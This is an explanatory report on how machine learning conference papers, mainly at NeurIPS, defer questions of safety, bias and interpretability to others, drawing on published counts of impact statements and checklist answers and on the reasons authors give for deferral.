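# How machine learning papers leave safety, bias and interpretability questions to others

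## What does it mean for a paper to leave a safety question to someone else?

Many machine learning conference papers are capability papers, whose main contribution is a model, method or dataset that performs better than earlier ones or does something new. Such work raises questions about harm, including whether someone could misuse the model, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people, and whether anyone can tell how it arrives at its outputs. Authors sometimes respond with a deferral, meaning that they name the question and then assign it to other people or to later work.

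*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) leaves a safety question to later research. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one, such as recognising an unfamiliar object, from a few labelled pictures. The training takes a lot of computer memory because the system has to process all of a task's example images, up to 1,000 of them, before it can make an adjustment. The researchers found a way to use less memory. Discussing the method's effects on society, they wrote that "further study of uncertainty quantification in meta-learning approaches will be essential" to limit the harm if anyone deployed it in the real world. Uncertainty quantification means measuring how confident a model should be in each answer. Without it, a classifier can mislabel a medical scan and still report full confidence.

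The authors had identified a real gap, but in that sentence they named no person, group or date for filling it. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) quote the sentence as an example of authors pushing the work into the future. They read 231 impact statements from the same conference and year as this one, and they interpret the sentence as assigning responsibility to the research community at large. This single case shows what a deferral looks like, but not how common deferrals are.

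### How a paper reaches publication

The meta-learning paper appeared at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest venues. The program chairs reported more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). Other leading AI conferences run a similar cycle, so this section uses the NeurIPS rules for 2026 as an example.

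Authors submit a paper as one anonymous PDF. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers allows nine pages of main text, followed by references, appendices and a paper checklist of questions answered yes, no or not applicable. The work may already be public when it is submitted. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names, and Bronskill and colleagues put a first version online on 2 July 2021 and replaced it that October. Other people can read about the method in a preprint even if the conference rejects the paper after peer review.

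Several researchers then review and score the submission, and an area chair oversees the process. In the NeurIPS (2026) calendar for reviewers, authors received their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to write a rebuttal, the written reply to the reviewers. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued without the authors for another week. A rebuttal can be up to 10,000 characters per review and may report new results, but authors cannot revise the paper itself during this period, so they can only make the additions they promise after the decision.

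In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers introduce a step in which they ask area chairs to tell authors, before the rebuttal, which concerns they must address. The organisers explain that authors need not worry about any others. Their examples of critical concerns are a possibly incorrect proof, a missing baseline (an older method to compare against) and the placing of the work in context. An area chair who leaves a reviewer's question about bias off the list is, in effect, telling the authors that they can ignore it.

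Area chairs and more senior organisers decide whether to accept a paper. If it is accepted, its authors upload the final, camera-ready version, which has one extra page and which they are expected to update in response to the reviews. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and rebuttals of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers stay hidden unless their authors choose to release them. This is one reason rebuttals are harder for outsiders to study than finished papers.

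Safety can come up at several points along this route. Authors may raise it in a limitations section, which covers what their work does not show or cannot do, or in an impact statement, which covers its possible effects on society. NeurIPS does not require a separate impact statement, and authors can discuss these effects anywhere within the page limit. The checklist has questions on limitations, negative impacts and safeguards for releasing risky models. In the rebuttal, authors answer whatever the reviewers have raised. A reviewer or area chair can also flag a paper for ethics review, an extra review by people recruited for that purpose. Ethics reviewers comment and the authors may reply, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only in extreme cases.

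*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) points out that by the time reviewers read a submission, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) contrasts peer review with funding bodies and institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, which step in much earlier. A reviewer who asks for a bias test is asking for an addition to a nearly finished project, so it is tempting to reply that the test is future work.

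### Four responses to a safety question

Suppose a team has built an image generator, and the question is whether someone could use it to fake photographs of real people. The team can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the authors do | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | They never mention the question. | "Our generator produces sharper faces than any earlier system, at half the cost." |
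| Denial | They state that the work raises no such question. | "As this is a research prototype, we foresee no negative impact on society." |
| Deferral | They name the question and assign it to others or to later work. | "Our generator could produce fake photographs of real people, and we leave methods for detecting them to future work." |
| Action | They do some of the work themselves, by testing for the harm or reducing it. | "We requested portraits of 200 public figures, got 31 good likenesses, and retrained the generator without those people's photographs." |

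A paper usually raises several questions, and its team may handle each one differently. They might test their generator for bias, defer the detection of fakes and never mention how the model works inside. Calling the whole paper "responsible" or "irresponsible" would hide most of these differences.

A mitigation, meaning a step that reduces a harm, can count as action or deferral. Authors who design and build a filter have acted, while those who only write that users should install one have deferred, even if the advice is sensible. Liu and colleagues keep this distinction by counting proposed and implemented mitigations separately.

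Some statements are hard to classify. In *Coresets for Clustering with Missing Values* (2021), Vladimir Braverman and colleagues conceded that methods for clustering (sorting data points into groups) have potential problems with fairness and privacy, and added that they expected their own research to bring no new ones. Liu and colleagues read this as assigning responsibility to the subfield, but it is also partly a denial that the paper itself contributes to the problems.

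Omission poses a different problem, because it leaves no text to examine. The NeurIPS checklist helps a little. On limitations, it defines "n/a" to mean that the paper has none, and "no" to mean that it has some which the authors do not discuss. Authors who have written nothing about limitations and answer honestly must therefore either say that the paper has none or admit that they left them out. The organisers set a fairly low standard for a good answer. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work, and a plain deferral meets the minimum requirement to document them.

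### Safety, bias and interpretability

In this report, safety covers serious harm to people from a system's use, misuse or failure, including harm from behaviour its developers did not intend. This is close to the NeurIPS code of ethics, under which researchers should consider foreseeable ways their technology could "harm, injure or kill people" through direct application, side effects or misuse. Safety also covers security holes that an attacker could exploit.

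Bias means that a model or dataset puts people at a disadvantage because of their gender, race, sexuality or a similar characteristic. A face recogniser that fails more often on darker skin is biased in this sense. (Statisticians also use the word for any systematic error in an estimate, which is a different matter.)

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how a model reaches its outputs. It differs from safety and bias because a model that nobody can interpret does not hurt anyone by that fact alone, though it leaves people with fewer ways to notice or explain a harm. The NeurIPS review form reflects this difference. It has a box for major concerns about "Safety and security" and another for "Discrimination, bias, and unfairness", but none for interpretability, so a reviewer who worries about it has to raise it as an ordinary technical criticism. In its separate reviewing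 guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) mentions interpretability as one measure by which authors might evaluate a method built for a particular real-world use.

Different people study safety, bias and interpretability. Bias researchers compare error rates across groups and often borrow from law and social science. Safety researchers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, or look for ways to keep it under control. Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside the network. Why, then, do capability papers so easily put off all three at once?

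Papers probably leave safety, bias and interpretability to others partly because they can improve their main metric without addressing any of the three. A classifier can gain two points of accuracy while remaining biased, exploitable and opaque. All three also depend on where someone eventually deploys the model, which researchers developing a general method often don't know. And conferences tend to ask about harms together. The 2021 NeurIPS checklist put disinformation, surveillance, fairness, privacy and security under a single prompt about societal impact, so one vague sentence could address all of them. This explanation is an inference from how conferences score papers and lay out their forms, and isn't based on a count.

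The questions are also hard to separate in practice. Someone who finds that a face recogniser fails on darker skin will want to know why, which is an interpretability question, and whether the failure could lead to a wrongful arrest, which is a safety question.

### When conferences began to ask

The formal requirements are recent. Besides NeurIPS, the main venues that have them are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology and include EMNLP.

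| Year | Proposal or requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | Brent Hecht and colleagues' proposal to change peer review |
| 2020 | NeurIPS broader impact statement |
| 2021 | NeurIPS paper checklist |
| 2023 | ACL "Limitations" section |
| 2024 | ICML impact statement |
| 2025 | EMNLP publication of authors' checklist answers |

Some later papers, including the one by Nishi and colleagues, date the Hecht proposal to 2021, but they cite the same text. The venues have also copied from one another. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the ACL conferences, based its checklist largely on NeurIPS's.

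### Deferral and ordinary scoping

Every paper leaves something out, because nine pages is little space and researchers who had to settle every related question first would never publish. Conferences accept this. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and allows a paper about a negative result to leave the remedy to future work. If Bronskill and colleagues had left it to others to try their method on sound recordings, that would have been a normal and reasonable limit on scope.

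A gap in a paper is a safety matter when the missing part bears on harm. How much it does depends on how close the work is to being used and what it would be used for. NeurIPS tells authors that a paper improving image generators might mention deepfakes (fabricated pictures or videos of real people), but that a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not. Meta-learning for image classification falls somewhere between the two. Not knowing how a classifier reaches its outputs matters much more if it sorts tumours than if it sorts holiday photographs.

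Leaving out something that bears on harm can still be the right choice. A team that shows how a widely used safety filter fails, but has no fix, does more good by publishing than by waiting, because other people can't fix a flaw they don't know about. Calling a passage a deferral is therefore not a criticism.

It also matters whether anyone takes up the question. The same authors might do so in a later paper, or a company's testing staff might run the missing check before release. Often the handover is much looser. Liu and colleagues observe that when authors pass a problem on to practitioners, they tend to urge "caution" or "care" and hand over a large, undefined task with little guidance. A hospital engineer who reads such a warning learns that a danger exists but very little about what to test.

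The meta-learning paper did at least leave a specific problem, uncertainty quantification, that others might take up, since researchers had been working on it for years before 2021. Finding out whether anyone did so for this method would require searching the work that came after the paper.

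## How often do papers discuss harms, and how often do they act on them?

Bronskill and colleagues wrote about the harm their meta-learning method could do, which put them in a minority at NeurIPS 2021. About a third of that year's papers contained an impact statement. The best estimate available is that researchers named a harm and also did something about it themselves in fewer than one paper in a hundred.

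Nearly everything known about these rates comes from counts. Researchers choose a set of papers, define what qualifies as a discussion of harm, and then read the papers or search them by computer. Their definitions differ so much that a rise or fall between two studies may come from the method alone. Every count also mixes capability papers with theory papers and with papers whose whole purpose is to reduce a harm.

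### Before conferences asked

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded, among other things, how the paper treated possible negative effects.

| Treatment of negative effects | Share of papers |
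| --- | --- |
| No mention | 98% |
| Mention without discussion | 1% |
| Discussion | 1% |
| Discussion that deepens understanding of the harm | 0% |

With 100 papers, each percentage point is one paper. The last category required only the level of detail that authors normally give to technical implications. Pairs of annotators read 40 of the papers and agreed well on this question (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

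The 98 papers that left out harm included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, and none gave a reason for the omission. The annotators found almost nothing that could count as a denial or a deferral. The two papers that did mention harm discussed it mostly in abstract terms. Birhane and colleagues give the example of a paper that acknowledges "possible unwanted social biases" in real-world use but doesn't check its own model for any.

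Authors discussed benefits to society slightly more often than harms. They mentioned a societal need in 32% of the papers, and in 4% they argued rigorously that their work would serve it. They praised their method's performance in 96%.

Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because other researchers imitate them, so the 98% may not hold for the thousands of papers that few people cite. They would also have missed any paragraph on misuse that appeared in an appendix or in the middle of a paper. They probably missed few, because neither conference asked for such a paragraph before 2020.

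### 2020, when every paper needed a statement

NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020. About 9% of submissions lacked one, according to the program chairs, but accepted papers had to include one in the camera-ready version. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, so its figures have no sampling error.

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the team included people whose main contribution was that analysis. This one statement raised the average for language papers from 223 words to 340. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, fewer than the 265 in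 health papers, even though face recognition and deepfakes both come from vision research.

Ashurst and colleagues also counted the papers whose authors had, in effect, declined to write a statement. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out, including 45 of the 74 whose short statements were ambiguous. The share would have been 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements as opting out, and 11% if they had counted all of them.

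Opting out was more common in theoretical work, at 25% of papers in theory and 24% in optimization, compared with 2% in applications. NeurIPS had told authors that very theoretical or general work could go without a discussion, so many of those who opted out were following instructions. The 60-word rule also overstates participation, because a 70-word explanation of why a theorem has no effect on society counted as taking part.

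Nobody seems to have directly counted how many of the 2020 statements named a harm. The nearest figure comes from a word search by Ashurst and colleagues, who found a synonym of "negative" in 80% of statements and a synonym of "positive" in 90%. They rightly call the measure a crude proxy. The average statement contained 3.6 "negative" words, a lot for seven sentences, and machine learning researchers use the word "negative" in many technical senses, such as for a test result or a class of training examples. The search can also miss a harm described in plain terms, such as a wrongful arrest. The 80% figure is therefore only a rough indication that most authors wrote something about harms.

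For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements in random order and stopped after 300, when new ones no longer added new themes. The most frequent theme was efficiency, at 30%, which authors mostly presented as a technical merit. Bias came up in 24% of statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. With a sample of 300, each share could be off by about five percentage points.

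These are shares of statements that touch on a topic, whether as a danger or as a selling point. Both kinds of mention were common:

| Topic | Share of 300 statements | Mentioned as a benefit | Mentioned as a harm or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 24% | Varied unlabelled data can offset a skewed dataset | Genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry |
| Privacy | 19.3% | A model can run on a phone, so personal data stays there | The method could single people out by their activity patterns |
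| Interpretability | 10.3% | Users can see how a model amplifies bias | People may be unable to make sense of what individual agents do |
| Environment | 10% | Training takes less energy | The method itself consumes a lot of energy |
| Labour | 6.3% | Skilled workers become more productive | Automated calls could replace community health workers |
| Media | 6% | The method could detect fake news | The method could help people to produce it |

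The 24% for bias therefore overstates how many authors admitted that their own work might be biased. Some authors also used "bias" in the statistical sense, and Nanayakkara and colleagues often could not tell which sense an author meant. Interpretability came up less than half as often as bias, and it is not among the 30 most frequent words about society in the full set of statements, where "privacy" appears 403 times and "safety" 202 times.

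The same 300 statements offer the closest thing to a count of deferrals. In 72 of them (24%), the authors recommended a way to reduce harm and indicated who should carry it out, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers. In 22 (7.3%), they made a recommendation but did not specify who should carry it out. If the two groups don't overlap, 94 statements (31%) contain a recommendation.

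Not all of those 94 are deferrals, because a few authors took on a task themselves, for example by promising to join policy discussions. Many deferrals must also be missing from the figure, since an author can hand over a problem without recommending anything. Most of the recommendations (62 statements) were about making AI safe or effective to use. Only 19 concerned fairness and 16 concerned privacy, although far more authors had raised those topics, with bias coming up about four times as often as suggestions for addressing it.

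### 2021, and the step from words to action

For 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement and encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts wherever they liked. Liu and colleagues could no longer look for a section with a fixed heading, so they wrote a program to search each paper and its appendices for five phrases: "broader impact", "societal impact", "broad impact", "social impact" and "negative impact". It found at least one of them in 768 of 2,334 papers, or 32.9%. Statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, somewhat shorter than the year before. (How much of the drop from near-universal statements to a third came from the new rule is a separate question.)

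The researchers then read a random 231 of the 768 statements. They found a proposed mitigation in 26 and an implemented one in 5. Theirs is the only one of these counts to measure action as well as discussion, because it separates implemented mitigations from proposed ones.

Five of the 231 statements, or 2.2%, described a mitigation that the authors had carried out. If the same rate holds for all 768 statements, about 17 of the conference's 2,334 papers, or 0.7%, contained such a mitigation. The same calculation for the 26 proposals gives about 86 papers, or 3.7%.

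| | Statements read | Share of statements | Estimated papers | Share of all 2,334 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed a mitigation | 26 of 231 | 11.3% | 86 | 3.7% |
| Carried one out | 5 of 231 | 2.2% | 17 | 0.7% |

Five is a small number to build on. Another random sample might easily have contained three such statements, or nine. The usual 95% interval for 5 out of 231 runs from about 0.9% to 5% of statements, which corresponds to between 0.3% and 1.6% of all papers. For proposals, the range is 2.6% to 5.3% of all papers. (The true ranges are slightly narrower, because the sample took in almost a third of the statements that existed.)

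The search program is a bigger worry. An author might discuss deepfakes under the heading "Ethical considerations" and never use any of the five phrases. To see how often this happened, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers that the program had passed over, and found no discussion of societal impact. That is reassuring, but a dozen is a small sample. If the program had missed a discussion in a fraction *p* of those 1,566 papers, the chance of drawing twelve without a miss would be (1 − *p*)¹², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%. The check is therefore compatible with a miss rate of more than one in five. If they had read 100 papers and found nothing, that upper limit would have been about 3%.

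At a miss rate of 22%, the program would have overlooked about 345 papers, and the share of papers with a discussion of impact would rise from 33% to 48%. This difference matters a great deal for the claim that most authors ignored the subject, but much less for the finding about action. If mitigations and proposals were as common in the overlooked papers as in the ones the program found, the estimate for mitigations carried out would rise from 0.7% to 1.0% of all papers, and the estimate for proposals from 3.7% to 5.4%.

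The estimate also assumes that authors who wrote no statement took no action, though some surely did. A method for training on medical records without exposing patients reduces a harm even if the paper never mentions "societal impact". The 0.7% may not include such papers, so it is best read as the share of papers in which authors named a harm and reported building a remedy for it. The undercount is probably smaller for capability papers in the strict sense, where reducing harm is not the main contribution.

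On the other hand, Liu and colleagues were lenient about what they accepted as a mitigation. One of the 26 proposals was a warning that an algorithm might help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them, with an instruction to make sure it "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts". By the definitions used here, that is a very broad deferral. One of the mitigations carried out was an approximation that reduces the computation needed to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The paper presented it as a remedy for the environmental cost of training, but faster training was a goal of the research anyway. A stricter reader would have counted fewer than 26 proposed mitigations and perhaps fewer than 5 carried out.

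We know only partly what the other authors did instead. They pointed to malicious users in 14% of the 231 statements and to use outside the intended setting in 18%. In 8% they denied that theoretical work has any societal impact. In 36% they discussed positive effects, usually next to negative ones, although NeurIPS had asked only about the negative. Liu and colleagues, whose study of deferral is the most careful, did not count how often authors passed responsibility to others.

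### Larger counts, up to 2024

Because reading statements by hand is slow and the number of papers has grown about tenfold in a decade, later researchers have turned to software. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, gathered 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They labelled 1,000 sentences by hand for whether each expressed an ethical value or a concern about society, and trained a simple classifier to do the same. They also had a language model extract each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, so the classifier could label that too.

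The classifier labelled 12% of the research questions as societal. The level of societal content rose and fell over the eleven years without a clear trend, which is a little surprising because several large conferences introduced impact statements, checklists and ethics reviews during that period. These measures may still have had an effect, since the classifier was applied only to the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and discussions of harm written to satisfy a conference often appear elsewhere.

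The 12% also includes papers on using AI for beneficial purposes, such as healthcare, climate and hate speech detection, which may not discuss its dangers, so it isn't a count of papers on harms. The researchers drew their papers from four categories, including "Computers and Society", which would raise the figure. Only 8% of papers by teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers, who write most capability papers, had a societal question, compared with 35% for teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar.

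Markus and colleagues report that 26% of all the sentences they examined were societal, but their averages for the four types of team range from 7.8% to 20.9%. The 26% figure is hard to accept as it stands, because an overall average would normally fall between the lowest and highest of the group averages. It could be a little higher if longer papers were also more societal, but hardly by that much.

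*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to record how well 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 documented their experiments. The study was about reproducibility and did not look at harm. But the same method could presumably show whether papers test for the harms they name, at least if people first labelled a good number of papers by hand to check the model's answers against. Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and basic classifiers on their own material and found that these missed points expressed subtly. Language models are much better at detecting subtle meaning than those tools, so the old result is a reason to check their answers but no longer a reason to avoid using them.

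### Reports on new models

Companies often describe their most capable models in their own reports, which no conference reviews. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each one on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

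Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers found their material. They searched for outside studies using the seven subjects, so every study they found was bound to deal with at least one, and they kept only those that were peer-reviewed. They included whatever existed from developers, even blog posts and press releases. This biases the comparison in favour of the outsiders. It doesn't affect the finding of a decline, which is based only on developers' material.

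The seven subjects also leave out much of what counts as safety in this report. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that outside safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research carried out with developers, because these cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. A company could publish thorough tests of whether its model can help someone make a weapon and still score badly. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many model reports from 2025 or 2026 include such tests.

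### Checklist answers in 2025 and 2026

The most recent large count of conference papers concerns language technology. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used a language model to extract the answers from 3,214 checklists that authors at EMNLP 2025 completed. They report that 53% of authors did not answer yes to the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"

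The extraction looks sound. The two researchers checked the results for 71 papers against the original documents and found three errors among 2,911 items. They were less careful with their totals. For example, they report the share of checklists with contradictory answers as 6% in the abstract and 15.5% in the main analysis, so their smaller figures need some caution.

Jinnath and Zhao describe the 53% as authors "dismissing" the risks of their work, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. A "no" may be an honest admission of an omission, while "n/a" is closer to a denial. The researchers mention 223 "no" answers to the risk question among the 1,809 papers in the conference's main track, or about 12%. If that number is complete and the 53% applies to the same papers, then roughly 41% of authors answered "n/a", more than three times the share who answered "no".

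Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. On the risk question, 17% of them left the explanation blank, compared with only 3% on the question about reporting the use of AI assistants, so carelessness with forms can't be the whole reason. Jinnath and Zhao judged the written explanations by length and treated any of ten words or fewer as inadequate, although they concede that a short answer can be perfectly good.

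The other 47% said yes, which means only that they believed, or were willing to state, that their paper discussed risks. Some of them directed readers to a limitations section that contained just technical details. Jinnath and Zhao did not check how often this happened, so the share of papers with a real discussion of risk could be well below 47%. A yes also doesn't show whether the authors did anything about the risk. The 47% and the 33% from NeurIPS 2021 are not evidence that authors have improved, because the first figure comes from authors' own answers on a compulsory form in one field, and the second from a program that examined papers in another.

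There seems to be no comparable count for NeurIPS, ICML or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 or 2026. The 2020 and 2021 figures are still the best available for NeurIPS, but they describe how authors wrote before ChatGPT, under rules that no longer apply, so they are better treated as history than as an estimate of current practice. A count at ICML would be harder because the conference supplies a standard sentence that authors can use as their statement.

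Anyone who wants to count how many papers discuss harms can use the NeurIPS checklist, which asks whether a paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", as quoted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Authors must also justify their answers, and two papers from 2026 show why those justifications would need reading too. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), on getting more varied text out of a trained model, answered "n/a" because the work was foundational and introduced no new risks beyond those of the underlying models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) answered "yes". It described its own impacts as negligible, but saw "clear potential negative impacts" in the field as a whole and discussed these in the appendices. Counting only the answers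 would put the two papers in opposite categories, although both said their own work added little or no harm.

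## What reasons do authors give for leaving the problem to others?

Authors who leave a harm to somebody else often give a reason, and the same few recur. Liu and colleagues looked for these reasons in impact statements from NeurIPS 2021. They asked whether authors seemed to believe they could do anything about the harm ("agency") and whether authors took on the job of dealing with it ("responsibility"). Many authors expressed no agency, and either denied responsibility or assigned it to someone else.

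| Argument | Statements making it (of 231) | Recipient of the problem | What the recipient gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work is theoretical | 18 (8%) | Nobody | Nothing |
| Malicious users would cause the harm | 33 (14%) | Unnamed defenders, such as platforms and police | A warning at most |
| Harm would come from use outside the intended setting | 41 (18%) | Users | A warning, sometimes with a condition to check |
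| The fault would lie in the input data | 23 (10%) | Whoever supplies the data | A warning |
| The whole subfield shares the problem | Not counted | Other researchers in the subfield | Nothing |
| Practitioners know their domain better | Not counted | Practitioners | A warning |
| Future work will address it | Not counted | Researchers in general | A topic, occasionally a method |

Liu and colleagues identified the recipients in the last three rows. The other four are inferences from how authors worded their statements.

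One statement can make several of these arguments, so the counts can't be added to get a total. They may also overstate how many authors were making excuses. Liu and colleagues treat any mention of a malicious user as a sign that the authors felt they had no control, but a team that disclosed a danger and then worked on it could write the same sentence. The 33 is best read as an upper limit on how many teams in the sample used malicious users as a reason to leave the problem alone.

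Six papers with checklists in the NeurIPS format, five of them from 2025 and 2026, show how some of the arguments have been worded more recently. They can't show how common any argument is.

### The work is theoretical

One of the 18 teams that made this argument wrote that "as a theoretical work, we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts". They denied that they foresaw any harm, so they left no problem for others to address.

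The denial is often correct. A proof that an algorithm converges slightly faster may have no traceable path to harm, and NeurIPS tells authors that it expects many papers to be foundational research. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied why large neural networks do well on data they have not seen. They proposed a measure, computed from the training run alone, that closely tracks how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. They answered "n/a" to the checklist question about societal impact, explaining that they were "not aware of a direct path" from this measure to a specific benefit or harm. That answer is hard to fault, and a longer one would probably have been padding.

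The argument is weaker when "theoretical" describes only the method and the result concerns something people use. In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) derived limits on how far the output of diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can stray from the data the models are supposed to imitate. They answered "yes" to the checklist question about whether they had discussed positive and negative impacts, then explained that they had no "societal or ethical concern" because the work was "mostly theoretical".

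Yet the same team notes in the paper that a network fitted perfectly to its training set would only memorise it. If the training pictures show real people, memorisation is a privacy problem, and a theory of when models generalise could help engineers avoid it. So the team had a relevant social effect to discuss, and it might have been a favourable one.

Other theorists have found impacts to discuss. By the generous count of Ashurst and colleagues, three quarters of theory papers at NeurIPS 2020 made some attempt at an impact statement. In one that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, Chen and colleagues explained that their theory gives conditions under which popular algorithms reduce the bias in a dataset and conditions under which they amplify it. Those conditions could help someone choose an algorithm for a hiring system.

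People can also do harm by trusting a theorem too much. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked when a language model that has learned to reason on one kind of problem can handle problems with a different structure. They proved, under stated assumptions, that one way of encoding word positions works better than another when the same reasoning steps appear later in a text. They then trained 54 small models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and the encoding favoured by the theorem did better in 25 of 27 matched comparisons.

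The paper's checklist answer warns that someone could cite the mathematical bounds to certify a design as reliable for consequential reasoning "in place of task-specific evaluation". From that one sentence, an engineer can learn to test a design on its intended task rather than rely on the bounds. The experiments show why relying on them would be a mistake. In one comparison, the favoured encoding reached an accuracy of 54%, against 42% for the other, which is still hardly reliable. The answer treats deliberate misuse more briefly, describing any path to it from the work as indirect.

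### Malicious users would cause the harm

Scialom and colleagues warned in 2020 that "malicious actors can use the same technology to build tools detrimental to society", for example to spread fake news or impersonate people. The argument has force because whoever forges a video chooses to do so, and authors can't supervise everyone who reads their paper. Many capabilities also help both defenders and attackers. One team at NeurIPS 2021 pointed out that verifying a neural network exposes flaws, which can help its owners make it more robust or help an adversary exploit it.

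Some authors add that the misuse was already possible. Biggs and colleagues, also quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, wrote that their method improved on existing capabilities and was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". Readers can test such a claim by asking what a forger could do with the paper that they could not do before, which may well be nothing if the paper reports only a small gain in accuracy.

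The claim that a risk already existed is less convincing when a paper makes the harm easier to cause. Hong and colleagues, who developed a technique to make content creation more accessible, conceded that it could "lower the technical entry barrier" for people who want to produce harmful deepfakes. Deepfakes already existed, but a lower barrier lets more people make them.

Authors also control more than the argument implies. They decide whether to release their code or trained model, who can have it, and whether to publish a defence alongside an attack. The NeurIPS checklist gives examples of such steps, including gated release (access only for approved users) and ways to monitor misuse. A team that mentions malicious users but takes none of these steps leaves the problem to others it hasn't named, such as the platforms that have to find deepfakes. A general warning is of little use to these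 platforms, because they already know about deepfakes.

Authors mention only a few dangers. Liu and colleagues repeatedly found mentions of deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, although one team raised the possibility of biochemical weapons, a threat on a very different scale. Liu and colleagues also worry that focusing on malicious users draws attention away from well-meaning ones, whose mistakes call for a different remedy. Withholding code might stop a forger, but a hospital that relies too heavily on a model needs to know the model's limits, and secrecy would make that harder.

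In two of the 231 statements, authors claimed that the benefits would outweigh the harms. One of these teams urged "extra caution" about malicious applications, then said it believed such advances "will do more good than harm". Liu and colleagues object that authors make such claims without weighing the benefits against the harms.

### The harm would come from use outside the intended setting

This argument is the most frequent of the four that Liu and colleagues counted, partly because they defined it broadly to include limits on what a model can do, warnings against particular tasks, and some forms of misuse. In *NeRV* (2021), a paper on representing videos as neural networks, Hao Chen and colleagues wrote that people could use the approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control".

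Every method works only under certain conditions, and its developers usually know them best, so authors help users by stating them. One team warned that its method for removing noise from images might not work if the noise didn't follow a particular family of statistical distributions. An engineer can check this by measuring the noise from a camera. The sentence from *NeRV* gives an engineer nothing to check, because it names no purpose to avoid.

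Even a precise boundary on intended use deals with only part of the problem. The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to consider harms from misuse, but also harms from a system used as intended, whether it gives wrong answers or works perfectly. If a police force commissions a face recogniser to identify peaceful protesters, accurate identifications can harm them even though the police are using the system as intended.

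Users may also cross the boundary without noticing. In another of the 2020 statements, the authors warned that "there may remain cases of interest when our approximations fail without warning". The admission is honest, but users can't guard against a failure they can't detect. Developers could sometimes add a check that flags unfamiliar inputs, and they are better placed to do so than anyone who uses their work.

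Liu and colleagues reject the assumption behind many of these statements that a method is neutral until someone deploys it, calling this a "false dichotomy between design and deployment". They also suggest that authors who keep writing that the consequences are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly, so a requirement meant to encourage reflection could discourage it. This is a conjecture, because the study examined authors' statements and did not measure their beliefs.

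### The fault would lie in the input data

One 2021 team wrote that its kind of learning "is only as good as the data used for training", and that biased data could lead to unfair results. Ioana Bica and colleagues similarly warned in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2021) that imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's decisions, could cause harm if the expert's approach is flawed.

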